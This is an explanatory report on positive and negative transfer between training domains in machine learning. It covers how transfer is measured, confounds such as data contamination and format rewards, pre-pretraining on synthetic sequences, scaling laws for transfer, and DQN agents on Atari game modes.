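# Positive transfer between domains in multitask and foundation-model training

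## What transfer between domains is and how it is measured

In machine learning, positive transfer between domains is the improvement a model shows on one kind of data after training on another kind. Transfer matters for systems that plan, because a planner predicts the results of its actions with a world model, which is what it has learned about how some part of the world behaves. If a general learning procedure gets its world models from data, it is an open question whether the system can plan only about the domains in that data or whether training in one domain also helps it plan in others.

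A domain is a body of data or tasks that researchers treat as one kind, such as program code, mathematics or Atari games. How they divide domains affects what counts as transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, sorted reasoning problems into six domains. They put writing a program under Code and predicting a program's output under Simulation. If learning to write programs makes a model better at predicting their output, that counts as transfer between domains under this division, but it would not if the two domains were merged. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, even separate puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves from a collection of 36 other kinds of logic puzzle.

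Transfer is positive when training on domain A raises performance in domain B above what it would be without A, and negative when training on A lowers it. Most of the difficulty sits in "without A". Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, pin the comparison down by fixing the learning algorithm. Write L(S, T) for the model that algorithm L produces from source data S and target data T, and R for a model's expected error in the target domain. Their "negative transfer gap" is then

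R(L(S, T)) − R(L(∅, T))

where ∅ means no source data at all. A gap above zero means that the source data did harm. The same algorithm has to appear on both sides, because a comparison with the best conceivable method for the target would mix up the effect of the data with the effect of the method.

The gap also depends on how much target data there is. With no labelled target examples, the baseline is close to guessing, so almost any source will look helpful. When there are plenty, even a slightly different source can reduce the model's performance. The same pair of domains can therefore show positive transfer with one amount of target data and negative transfer with another. This complicates measurement because *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes transfer learning as particularly useful where the target has few labels or none, and the baseline is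 weakest there.

Caruana (1997), *Multitask Learning*, strongly influenced the modern study of transfer between domains. Caruana trained small neural networks on several related tasks at once, with all the tasks sharing one hidden layer, the part of the network that forms intermediate features. In a simulated driving problem, the main task was to choose a steering direction from a strip of road image, and eight extra tasks involved predicting features such as the position of the road's edges. Steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best single-task network and 27.7% lower than the single-task average, although both kinds of network saw the same images. To check whether the content of the extra tasks mattered, Caruana shuffled their labels at random among the training examples, and the benefit disappeared. In another experiment, a network learned to predict a robot's sensor readings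 at four distances. Error at 8 metres fell by 10.9%, while error at 1 metre rose by 2.7%, though the rise was not statistically significant. Caruana conjectured that hard tasks may improve while easy ones get worse as a result.

Caruana's tasks all came from one domain. Foundation models made it natural to ask about transfer between domains. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Their training has two phases. Pretraining is the first and largest; for language models it usually means predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a mixed corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and produces what is called a base model. Post-training then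 refines the base model, either by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the latter is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Web-scale pretraining corpora contain some data from nearly every domain, so "no training on B" is hard to take literally. A held-out domain is one that researchers deliberately exclude from training and use only for testing, but the term often means that they excluded it only from post-training. Claims of zero-shot transfer, meaning performance in a new domain with no training on it, need the same caution because the model may have seen that domain during pretraining.

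### Four designs

The simplest way to measure transfer is to remove one domain from the training mix, retrain, and compare scores on other domains. Longpre and colleagues (2024) did this with code and found that question answering got worse. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the experiment did not control for data volume. Removing the code also made the corpus smaller, so the loss could have come from having less data of any kind.

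A variant of removal leaves the test domain out of training. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a model learned to predict how the state of a toy planning problem changes after an action. After training on eight planning domains, it scored 9.2% on a ninth, against 4.2% for an untrained model. The cross-domain tests in *REASONING GYM* (2025) also exclude training data from the test domain. This method measures the combined effect of the training domains, but researchers cannot tell from it which domains helped or whether one did harm that the others made up for.

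Experiments that mix domains have to decide what to do about the total. In a fixed-budget comparison the total amount of training data stays constant, so adding code pushes out text. In an additive comparison the code comes on top of an unchanged amount of text, so the total grows. If m is the share of code in the mix, the fixed-budget design has

code = m × total, text = (1 − m) × total

and the additive design has

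total = text / (1 − m).

For example, Petty and colleagues used a baseline of 132 billion text tokens. At 25% code, the fixed-budget mix has 0.75 × 132 = 99 billion text tokens and 33 billion code tokens. The additive mix keeps all 132 billion text tokens and adds 44 billion code tokens, for a total of 132 / 0.75 = 176 billion.

| Share of code | Fixed budget: text | Fixed budget: code | Additive: text | Additive: code | Additive: total |
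|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 | 0 | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| 25% | 99 | 33 | 132 | 44 | 176 |
| 50% | 66 | 66 | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 118.8 | 132 | 1,188 | 1,320 |

*Billions of tokens, calculated from the formulas above.*

The last row shows why the additive design needs an upper limit, which was 50% in the experiment that supplied the baseline. It also shows a problem with the fixed budget at the extremes, where a model trained on only 13.2 billion tokens of text may do badly on a test simply because it can't interpret the question.

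Under a fixed budget, a gain is strong evidence that the code was more useful for that test than the text it replaced. A loss is ambiguous, because the code may have interfered with something or the missing 33 billion tokens of text may have contained facts needed for the test. The additive design removes that ambiguity by keeping all the text, but a gain might then come from 44 billion extra tokens of anything. Ruling this out requires another baseline trained on 176 billion tokens of pure text. Comparing the additive mix with that baseline is again a fixed-budget comparison, at a larger budget. No single pair of runs can add code while keeping both the text and the total constant.

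Pretraining on A and then fine-tuning on B is the usual way to build a working model, and Bommasani and colleagues call pretraining the dominant approach to transfer within deep learning. Measuring transfer in this setup requires a comparison with a model trained on B from scratch. The pretrained model can show a benefit by reaching a higher final score, or the same score with fewer examples of B. That benefit may be large after a thousand examples and gone after a million, so the more informative studies report the whole learning curve rather than a single end point.

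The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model on science questions by reinforcement learning, and it scored 38.3% on a science test. The score was 40.8% when mathematics training came first and 25.4% when it came afterwards. The 2.5-point gain is the transfer that the design is meant to measure. The 12.9-point loss is forgetting, which also counts as negative transfer but reflects the effect of later training on a skill the model already had.

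In the most informative design, researchers train one copy of a model on each source domain, test every copy on every target domain, and arrange the scores in a matrix with sources as rows and targets as columns. The diagonal scores measure in-domain performance, and the others measure transfer. The matrix shows whether transfer is asymmetric, such as when training on A helps with B much more than the reverse, and whether it is limited to isolated cases. In the planning study's nine-by-nine matrix, the only notable transfer was from Ferry to Logistics, at 22.3%, which the paper attributes to the transport vocabulary the two problems share.

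Matrices still need careful reading. Cheng and colleagues gave each of their six domains 3,000 training examples, which equalises the number of examples but not their length or difficulty. They also scaled the colours in each column of their task-by-task chart from that column's lowest score to its highest, so a column whose scores span two points shows the same range of colour as one whose scores span forty. A matrix of single sources also doesn't measure the effect of combining them, and two domains that have no effect separately might help together.

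### Recovered share

Raw gains in different columns are hard to compare. Ten points on a test where in-domain training yields twelve is nearly everything there was to get; ten points where it yields sixty is not much. The recovered share puts both on one scale:

recovered share = (score after training elsewhere − starting score) / (score after in-domain training − starting score)

In an invented example, a model scores 40% on a physics test. Training on physics problems raises the score to 70%, while the same amount of training on chess puzzles raises it to 52%. The recovered share is (52 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 40%. If the chess training had instead lowered the score to 34%, the share would be −20%. The share can also exceed 100%, and it is meaningless when in-domain training hardly helps, because the denominator is then too small.

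The ratio is this report's own calculation, not a standard statistic. Calculating it requires all three scores from the same model on the same test, and published work often omits one, most commonly the starting score.

Even a published starting score can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues trained the same base model on four domains and recorded its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, at the first step of each run. The values ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. The logic-trained run rose from 36.4% to 60.6%, and the mathematics-trained run from 40.6% to 66.3%. Dividing the logic run's gain by the mathematics run's gain gives a recovered share of 94%. Using 40.6% as the starting score for both runs lowers that share to 78%, so small differences between recovered shares are probably not worth interpreting.

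### What can pass for transfer

Scores in B can go up after training on A for reasons that have little to do with A teaching anything about B.

Hidden overlap between datasets is an obvious confound in measuring transfer. Source code is full of English comments, and web text that nominally contains no code usually contains some, so the training data of a "text" model and a "code" model differ less than the labels suggest. Datasets within a domain also share sources. When Cheng and colleagues pooled several mathematics collections and removed any question that appeared word for word inside another, they discarded 27.2% of the mathematics samples.

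Overlap between the pretraining corpus and the test, called data contamination, is a worse problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a test newer than both models, neither reproduced the missing text exactly in any case. If a model has memorised half of a test, training on almost anything might make it better at retrieving the answers, and the gain would appear in a matrix as transfer into mathematics.

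Unequal data volume is easier to spot but still common. Ma and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained on text and code with text-only models and attributed the mixed model's better reasoning to the code. Petty and colleagues estimated that the mixed model had seen about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models about 26.5 billion. The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning if one run lasts more steps than another.

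Scores also depend on answer format. An automatic grader looks for the final answer in a set place, such as a box or a tag, so a base model that solves the problem but puts the answer elsewhere gets no credit. Reinforcement learning on any domain with the same convention will teach the model where to put the answer, and its scores will rise in every domain that shares it.

Several experiments have measured how much of a model's improvement comes from learning the correct format by rewarding format alone, whether or not the answer is right. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained this way matched one rewarded for correct answers through the first 15 training steps, and the paper attributes roughly 85% of the improvement in that phase to format. The model barely improved after that, even after 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models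 with One Training Example* (2025) reports an improvement of about 29% on MATH500 from format reward alone, but a larger one from rewarding correct answers.

The starting score can also be artificially low. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in the official chat template, the markup that tells a model whose turn it is, sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen base models that had never trained on it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. A fair test measures the untrained model with the prompt that gives it the highest score. Cheng and colleagues instead trained each model until its validation accuracy levelled off, by which time it should have learned to follow the instructions. They also repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model that followed instructions better from the start. The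 pattern held at both sizes, so format is unlikely to explain the differences between their domains.

Elicitation is the hardest confound to deal with, and arguably more than a confound. It means training that brings out an ability the model already had from pretraining, rather than teaching a new one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took a partly trained version of OLMo-2, an open language model, and trained it further on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards assigned at random. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on held-out problems. When they dropped the instruction, every evaluation stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Because the questions contained no mathematics and the rewards carried no information about correctness, the model must already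 have had whatever ability it used to solve the held-out problems.

Those figures come from the best runs, and the average gains are much smaller. In a related experiment with another OLMo-2 checkpoint, Mao and colleagues report a mean gain of 4.5 points across sixteen runs, the best of which rose from 13.5% to 80%. This variation between runs may explain part of a disagreement with Wu and colleagues, who tried random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic, found training unstable and improvement unreliable, and concluded that contamination explained the gains others had seen on MATH500. Mao and colleagues also used synthetic problems, and they reject contamination as the full explanation. A few large gains among many flat runs would fit both sets of findings, but the models differ and the question remains unsettled.

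An improvement in mathematics after training on puzzles may not come from anything specific to puzzles, which complicates claims of transfer between domains. Cheng and colleagues suspect this of some of their own results. Mathematics, code and science, which are plentiful in pretraining data, improved readily after training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables mostly needed training examples of their own. They interpret the first pattern as a sign that training elicited abilities the model already had, and the second as a sign that reinforcement learning was teaching something new. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure how much of each domain the base model had seen.

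An elicited gain still counts as positive transfer, because the score in B is higher than it would have been without A. But its implications for planning are different. If the mathematical skill came from mathematics in the pretraining corpus, puzzle training has made the model better at using what its data already covered, but has not extended its skill beyond that data. A low starting score does not rule out elicitation. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic; after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

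## How training on one domain changes performance in another

A neural network normally uses the same parameters for every domain, so training it on one domain also changes its output in the others. Training on one domain helps another when the same parameter changes reduce error in both.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the model's error. Write θ for the parameters and L_A and L_B for the losses on two domains. The gradient g_A lists how steeply A's loss rises with each parameter, and g_B does the same for B. One step of gradient descent on A moves the parameters to θ − ηg_A, where η is the step size. If the step is small,

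L_B(θ − ηg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. In a two-parameter model with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (2, −1), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so a training step on A with step size 0.1 lowers B's loss by about 0.5. If g_B is (−1, 1) instead, the dot product is −3 + 1 = −2, and the same step raises B's loss by about 0.2.

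*A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) describes LESS, a data-selection method that gives each training example a signed score from a first-order gradient estimate of its influence on the target loss. This estimate holds only near one setting of the parameters. The gradients for both domains change during training, so domains that conflict early may agree later.

### Why A can help B while B hurts A

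A small gradient step on domain A changes domain B's loss by about −η(g_A · g_B), where η is the learning rate and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two domains' losses. A step on B changes A's loss by the same amount, because the dot product is the same in either order. To first order, then, plain gradient descent can't make A help B while B hurts A, although experiments do find pairs of domains where this happens.

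Siboni and Rostami generated eight types of question from 110 neuroscience papers, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which require chaining several facts together) and critiques of a study's methods. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples, split equally among some of the types, and tested it on a type it had not trained on. They then used regression to estimate how much training on each type helped or hurt performance on each of the others, compared with training on an average type. On Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.27 percentage points, while training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.24 points.

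Of 28 pairs of question types, only three on Qwen3-32B and four on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had transfer effects with clearly opposite signs in the two directions. There were none on a second corpus, made up of cancer abstracts, though its test set was about a tenth of the size. The effects differed in size much more often, in about half the pairs on the neuroscience corpus.

Adding multi-hop questions to a training mix lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.92 points. This is the total change, not the difference from what an average source would cause. Because the training budget was fixed, some or all of the loss could come from removing the examples that the multi-hop questions replaced.

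Several things can break the symmetry of the one-step formula, the simplest being a longer training run. The next term in the expansion of B's loss is (η²/2) g_Aᵀ H_B g_A, where H_B is the curvature of B's loss. The matching term for A uses B's gradient and A's curvature, so the two terms need not be equal, and the differences add up over thousands of steps.

The optimiser can make transfer between two domains asymmetric in a single step. Adam rescales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients, so its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. Suppose the gradients for domains A and B are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so under plain gradient descent a small step on either domain slightly raises the other's loss. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, a step on A uses (1, 1) and lowers B's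 loss, changing it by −0.1 × (−1 + 2) = −0.1. A step on B uses (−1, 1) and raises A's loss, changing it by −0.1 × (−3 + 1) = +0.2.

The possible gain also depends on the starting score. A model that scores 95% on A and 20% on B can gain at most five points on A, however useful B is, but up to 80 points on B. The metric may also hide or even reverse a small effect. Siboni and Rostami counted an open-ended answer as correct if its measured similarity to a reference answer passed 0.85, so an improvement from 0.70 to 0.80 did not raise the score. In two of their eight comparisons, selected mixes did slightly worse than a mix of all the types, but both losses became gains once they removed the threshold.

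### Shared structure without shared content

The gradient account doesn't explain why two domains would have similar gradients. One reason is overlapping content, since a fact about chemistry is useful in both a textbook and an exam. Domains with no content in common may also require similar computations, such as remembering an earlier item until its match appears. Researchers have tested this by training models on sequences that contain no language and then measuring how well they handle language.

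Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs, a kind of network common before transformers, on piano music, Java code with the comments removed, artificial brackets or random words. Each corpus had its own vocabulary. The researchers then froze the LSTM's weights and retrained only its word embeddings, which turn each word into numbers, on Spanish. This let the model learn Spanish vocabulary but not how to connect words to each other, so any skill at connecting them had to come from the first corpus.

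| First training corpus | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 514 |
| Random words at Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
| Matching pairs without nesting | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

*Averages over five runs by Papadimitriou and Jurafsky. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.*

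The rows for the two bracket corpora are the most informative. In the nested corpus, the last bracket to open is the first to close, as with clauses in a sentence. The other corpus has no hierarchy, and its main difference from random Spanish words is that each word appears twice, some distance apart. That difference alone cut perplexity by 323 points, and adding hierarchy brought no further gain. The useful skill seems to have been looking back for one relevant earlier token.

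Freezing the weights isolates what the model carried over from music, but the setup is artificial. People don't build Spanish models this way, and the baseline is an LSTM frozen with weights learned from random data. The experiment doesn't show whether music would help a model whose weights could also be trained on Spanish.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers briefly on a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules, and then trained all the parameters on English web text. They call the first phase pre-pretraining. The formal language that worked best has many kinds of bracket. Every bracket must close, but pairs can cross, as in ([)]. A one-billion-parameter model pre-pretrained on this language needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion that a model without pre-pretraining needed to reach the same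 loss.

The control experiments rule out several simpler explanations. Training first on random strings left the model worse off than skipping the first phase, so the extra training steps weren't enough by themselves. Training on strings that imitated the brackets' short-range statistics but not the matching rule also worked less well than training on the real brackets. A language that simply repeats a string, such as 123123, didn't lower the loss on English. In the smaller model, the gain from crossing brackets peaked at 500 steps of first-phase training and shrank with more.

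Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model reused its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a sequence. They identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on English, and then disabled the other half. The model did much better on English than when they kept a random half, which is fairly direct evidence that it used what it had learned from brackets to process English.

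Other researchers have since tried many kinds of sequence for initial training. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) first trains models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, music or protein sequences. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) attributes the benefit of music to attention weights that track long-range dependencies. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses data from simple algorithms and reports that transferring only certain layers sometimes works better than transferring the whole network. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses grids whose cells keep changing according to a rule set by a small random network, and reports that these grids worked better than two collections of natural text as a first training stage.

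Two larger studies disagree about how much of this holds in realistic training. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Starting with 500 steps of crossing brackets raised the average benchmark score by at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations of three model sizes and four pretraining mixes. Starting with 500 steps of ordinary text made almost no difference. The gains appeared only with synthetic tasks that made the model better at retrieving items from far back in the text, which fits the result for unnested pairs in the LSTM experiment. Hu and colleagues had attributed the benefit to the models' grasp of grammar, but the gains in this study did not track it.

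In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) counted the synthetic phase as part of the total compute budget, and it never did better than using the whole budget on natural text. They first reproduced the cellular-automata result, finding a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. When they drew the initial token embeddings from a narrower range, both models improved, but the model trained only on natural text improved more and the gap closed. When they instead gave the synthetic phase extra compute, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text but no longer helped at 1 billion. The models also lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once training on text began. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the models' performance on language.

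Some of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a single initialisation scheme and reset the optimiser between phases, including for the models that started on text. Stern and colleagues found that this reset hurt models that train on text in both phases, which would make synthetic data look better by comparison. But their largest model had 881 million parameters, so they did not test the sizes at which Yamaguchi and colleagues saw some of their clearest gains. Structure without shared content does seem to transfer when real text is scarce, but whether it helps in a large, well-tuned training run is still an open question.

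Transfer can also depend on what a model learns to track during training. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) used two synthetic domains with exact answers. In Folding, a model predicts where holes appear in a sheet after a series of folds and a punch; in GridShift, it follows marked cells as rows and columns slide. Their method trains the model to predict the exact state of the sheet or grid after each operation, as well as the final answer. They trained models on one domain, then trained them for 800 steps on the other. Compared with ordinary training on the first domain, the extra supervision raised the share of exactly correct answers by 8.5 percentage points from Folding to GridShift and 3.5 points from GridShift to Folding. The share rose in all five runs in each direction.

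Gokul and Meher interpret this as a reusable skill at executing steps. That is plausible, but both domains involve rearranging the cells of a grid, and the parts of the model that predict the state are set up the same way in each. To explain the mechanism, they predicted that the supervision would give step-by-step execution its own subspace inside the model, but deleting the subspace they found did no more damage than deleting a random one.

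### Competition for capacity and training budget

Two domains can compete for parameters even when neither contains anything misleading about the other. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, with a loss of (w − 1)² on domain A and (w + 1)² on domain B. Training on either domain alone can bring its loss to zero. When the two are weighted equally, the best value is w = 0, which leaves a loss of 1 on each. If a second parameter v is added to w only for B's inputs, both losses reach zero at w = 1 and v = −2. This competition should therefore weaken as models grow. Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to keep domains separate, since they send each token through only some of their parameters.

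Domains also compete for the training budget, and a larger model doesn't remove this competition, because every example from domain A takes the place of one from domain B. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) summarises earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that when a model trains on several modalities at once, the modalities sometimes compete and sometimes help each other.

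Siboni and Rostami's results provide a test of the capacity explanation. Replacing an average source with critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.3 to 11.6 points at every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If the problem were a shortage of parameters, a 53-fold increase should have eased it. However, they trained only a small set of added parameters, which has less capacity than the full model. Still, the pattern suggests that something in the critiques interfered, perhaps the style of answer they teach. When they trained Qwen3-32B on all seven other types in equal parts, its multi-hop accuracy rose only from 20% to 22%. Dropping the critiques and two other types raised it to 34%.

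Different domains may also suit different architectures. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted a network's activation functions (the curves it applies to its intermediate values) to one dataset. They then froze these curves and trained new models with them on other datasets. Only 128 numbers carried over from the first dataset.

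Across more than 6,000 small models, the fitted curves almost always beat the standard ones on their own dataset, but the gains often did not extend to other datasets. Curves fitted to mathematics made models worse than the baseline on language and code, and most did not even carry over from one type of mathematics question to another. Curves fitted to natural language transferred better, generally improving results on code and matching the baseline on mathematics. When Teney and colleagues fitted curves to text with its tokens scrambled, the results were very poor, so the useful curves reflected the structure of the text and not just its word frequencies.

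This is only indirect evidence of competition, because most of the models trained on a single dataset. The comparison closest to a direct test was within mathematics. Fitted curves raised accuracy by 1.3% for a model trained on all 56 question types, and by 3.5% to 7.5% for models trained on one type. A single curve for all the types seems to be a compromise. However, the models had at most 120 million parameters, and the study doesn't show whether larger ones would follow the same pattern.

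### How much target data pretraining replaces

The benefit of pretraining can be expressed as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that trained on Python alone. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained model's loss. When Python was scarce, their results fitted

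D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning set, N is the number of parameters (not counting embeddings), and k, α and β are constants. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, k rose to 210,000, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed at 0.38.

Because both exponents are below one, a tenfold increase in either variable multiplies the transferred data by much less than ten.

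| Change | Pretraining on text | Pretraining on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters: D_T | × 2.40 | × 2.40 |
| Ten times the Python: D_T | × 1.51 | × 1.25 |
| Ten times the Python: D_T / D_F | × 0.15 | × 0.12 |

*Calculated from the exponents: for example, 10^0.38 = 2.40.*

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters of transferred data, or 475 times the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 from the measured curve, so the formula is off by a factor of about two here. With ten times as much Python, the formula's ratio falls to 72. Larger models benefit more from pretraining, but the benefit shrinks as the amount of Python fine-tuning data grows. Stern and colleagues also found that the benefit of synthetic data vanished as natural text became plentiful.

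Hernandez and colleagues were surprised by how little adding the other programming languages helped. According to the two fits, it multiplies the transferred data by about eleven when there is almost no Python to train on, and by about four at 100,000 characters. They also checked whether stray Python in the English corpus could explain the transfer. The zero-shot performance of their larger models was about what they would expect from an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so they added that much real Python. If stray code were the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data increased by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

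Pretraining hurt small models when there was a lot of Python to train on. They never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size needs to get within 1% of its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare pretraining to a bad starting point that is hard to train away from. They did not check whether better tuning would fix it, and large models might behave differently.

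The law has two notable gaps. It covers transfer only from text (with or without other code) to Python. Hernandez and colleagues describe α as a directed measure of how close two domains are, but they never ran the reverse direction. It also has no term for the amount of pretraining data. Barnett addressed the second gap by fine-tuning 15 checkpoints of one model with 2.8 billion parameters on five datasets, and fitting

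L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no model could avoid. A, α and β are fitted constants, and α and β are not the exponents in the earlier law. The new term, G, is the transfer gap. As pretraining continues, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero but G stays, so only more fine-tuning data can reduce the remaining loss above E.

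The gap G varied widely, from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented biographies. It doesn't simply measure distance between domains, because the genome of a house cat had a smaller gap (0.55) than a statistics textbook (1.31). Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure that a model could learn, with or without pretraining.

Two domains can respond very differently to the same pretraining. For the mathematics papers, the fitted values imply that unlimited further pretraining would remove about 20% of the avoidable loss remaining at the last checkpoint, while ten times the fine-tuning data would remove about 13%. For the encyclopedia, the figures are about 2% and 25%. The exact percentages are unreliable because they are extrapolated from one model and very small fine-tuning sets, but the contrast makes sense. General text contains plenty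 of mathematics, whereas the encyclopedia describes people who don't exist, so other text can't supply facts about them.

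## Agents trained on a single game

Agents that learn one game from scratch allow a clean test of transfer. If a network starts from random weights, trains only on Breakout, and then plays another game well, the skill must have carried over from Breakout.

### One algorithm, a separate network for each game

DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm from DeepMind, learned to play dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Its network takes the current state s and outputs a number Q(s, a) for each possible action a. This number estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, training pushes the estimate towards

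R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward that followed the move, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor below one, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula contains nothing about any particular game, so the same algorithm works on Pong and Space Invaders. What the agent knows about Pong is all in the network's weights, and DeepMind trained a new set of weights for each game.

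The standard Atari benchmark encouraged researchers to train a separate agent for each game. Its goal, as Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) point out in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, is one learning algorithm that does well on as many games as possible. Training one network to play several games, or using one game to help learn another, is harder, and they knew of fewer successes.

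AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also combines a general method with game-specific weights. Its network estimates who will win from a position and how promising each move is. A tree search uses both estimates to look ahead while the program plays against itself, and the network then trains to predict the winner and the moves that the search explored most. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers generally train such models from scratch for every game. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns a world model that predicts the consequences of its moves instead of relying on the rules, but it too used a separate network, and therefore a separate world model, for each game.

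### Changed versions of the same game

Many Atari 2600 games came with alternative modes of play. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default modes of four games and tested it on nine other modes. They also fine-tuned the trained network on each new mode for another 50 million frames. In a further version, they regularised the first phase of training by randomly switching off some units (dropout) and penalising large weights, to discourage the network from fitting its training data too closely.

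| New mode | No further training | Fine-tuned | Regularised, then fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars change speed | 15.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: same traffic, harsher collisions | 0.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,425 |
| Hero: starts later still | 34 | 93 | 211 | 326 |
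| Breakout: hidden bricks | 43.4 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 259 | 926 | 1,034 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields, wider ship | 140 | 799 | 920 | 699 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 179 | 574 | 583 | 518 |

*Average game scores over five runs by Farebrother and colleagues. The last column is for 50 million frames on the new mode alone.*

Without further training, the agents did worse than agents trained from scratch in eight of the nine modes. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a road, and moving up while avoiding the cars works in every mode. But in a mode where some cars change speed, the agent trained on the default mode scored only about half as much as one trained from scratch on that mode. In the two harder Freeway modes, the default-mode agent's score rose early in its training and then fell as that training continued, a typical sign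 of overfitting.

Regularisation alone helped only a little, but fine-tuning the regularised agents beat training from scratch in eight of nine modes. Some of that advantage comes from extra training, since the fine-tuned agents had trained for 100 million frames in total. Compared with agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, they did better in six modes, and their leads in Space Invaders were within the variation between runs.

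The effect of transfer also depends on which layers are kept. When Farebrother and colleagues kept only the three convolutional layers, which process the image, and randomised the rest before fine-tuning, the score in Freeway's faster traffic fell from 25.4 to 0.7. The useful part was in the later layers, which turn visual features into actions. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning helped in these Freeway modes because the agent was already inclined to move up, so it found the rare rewards sooner. In Hero's later mode, keeping only the convolutional layers worked better, scoring 455 points against 211 for keeping every layer, so the old behaviour seems to have hindered the agent there.

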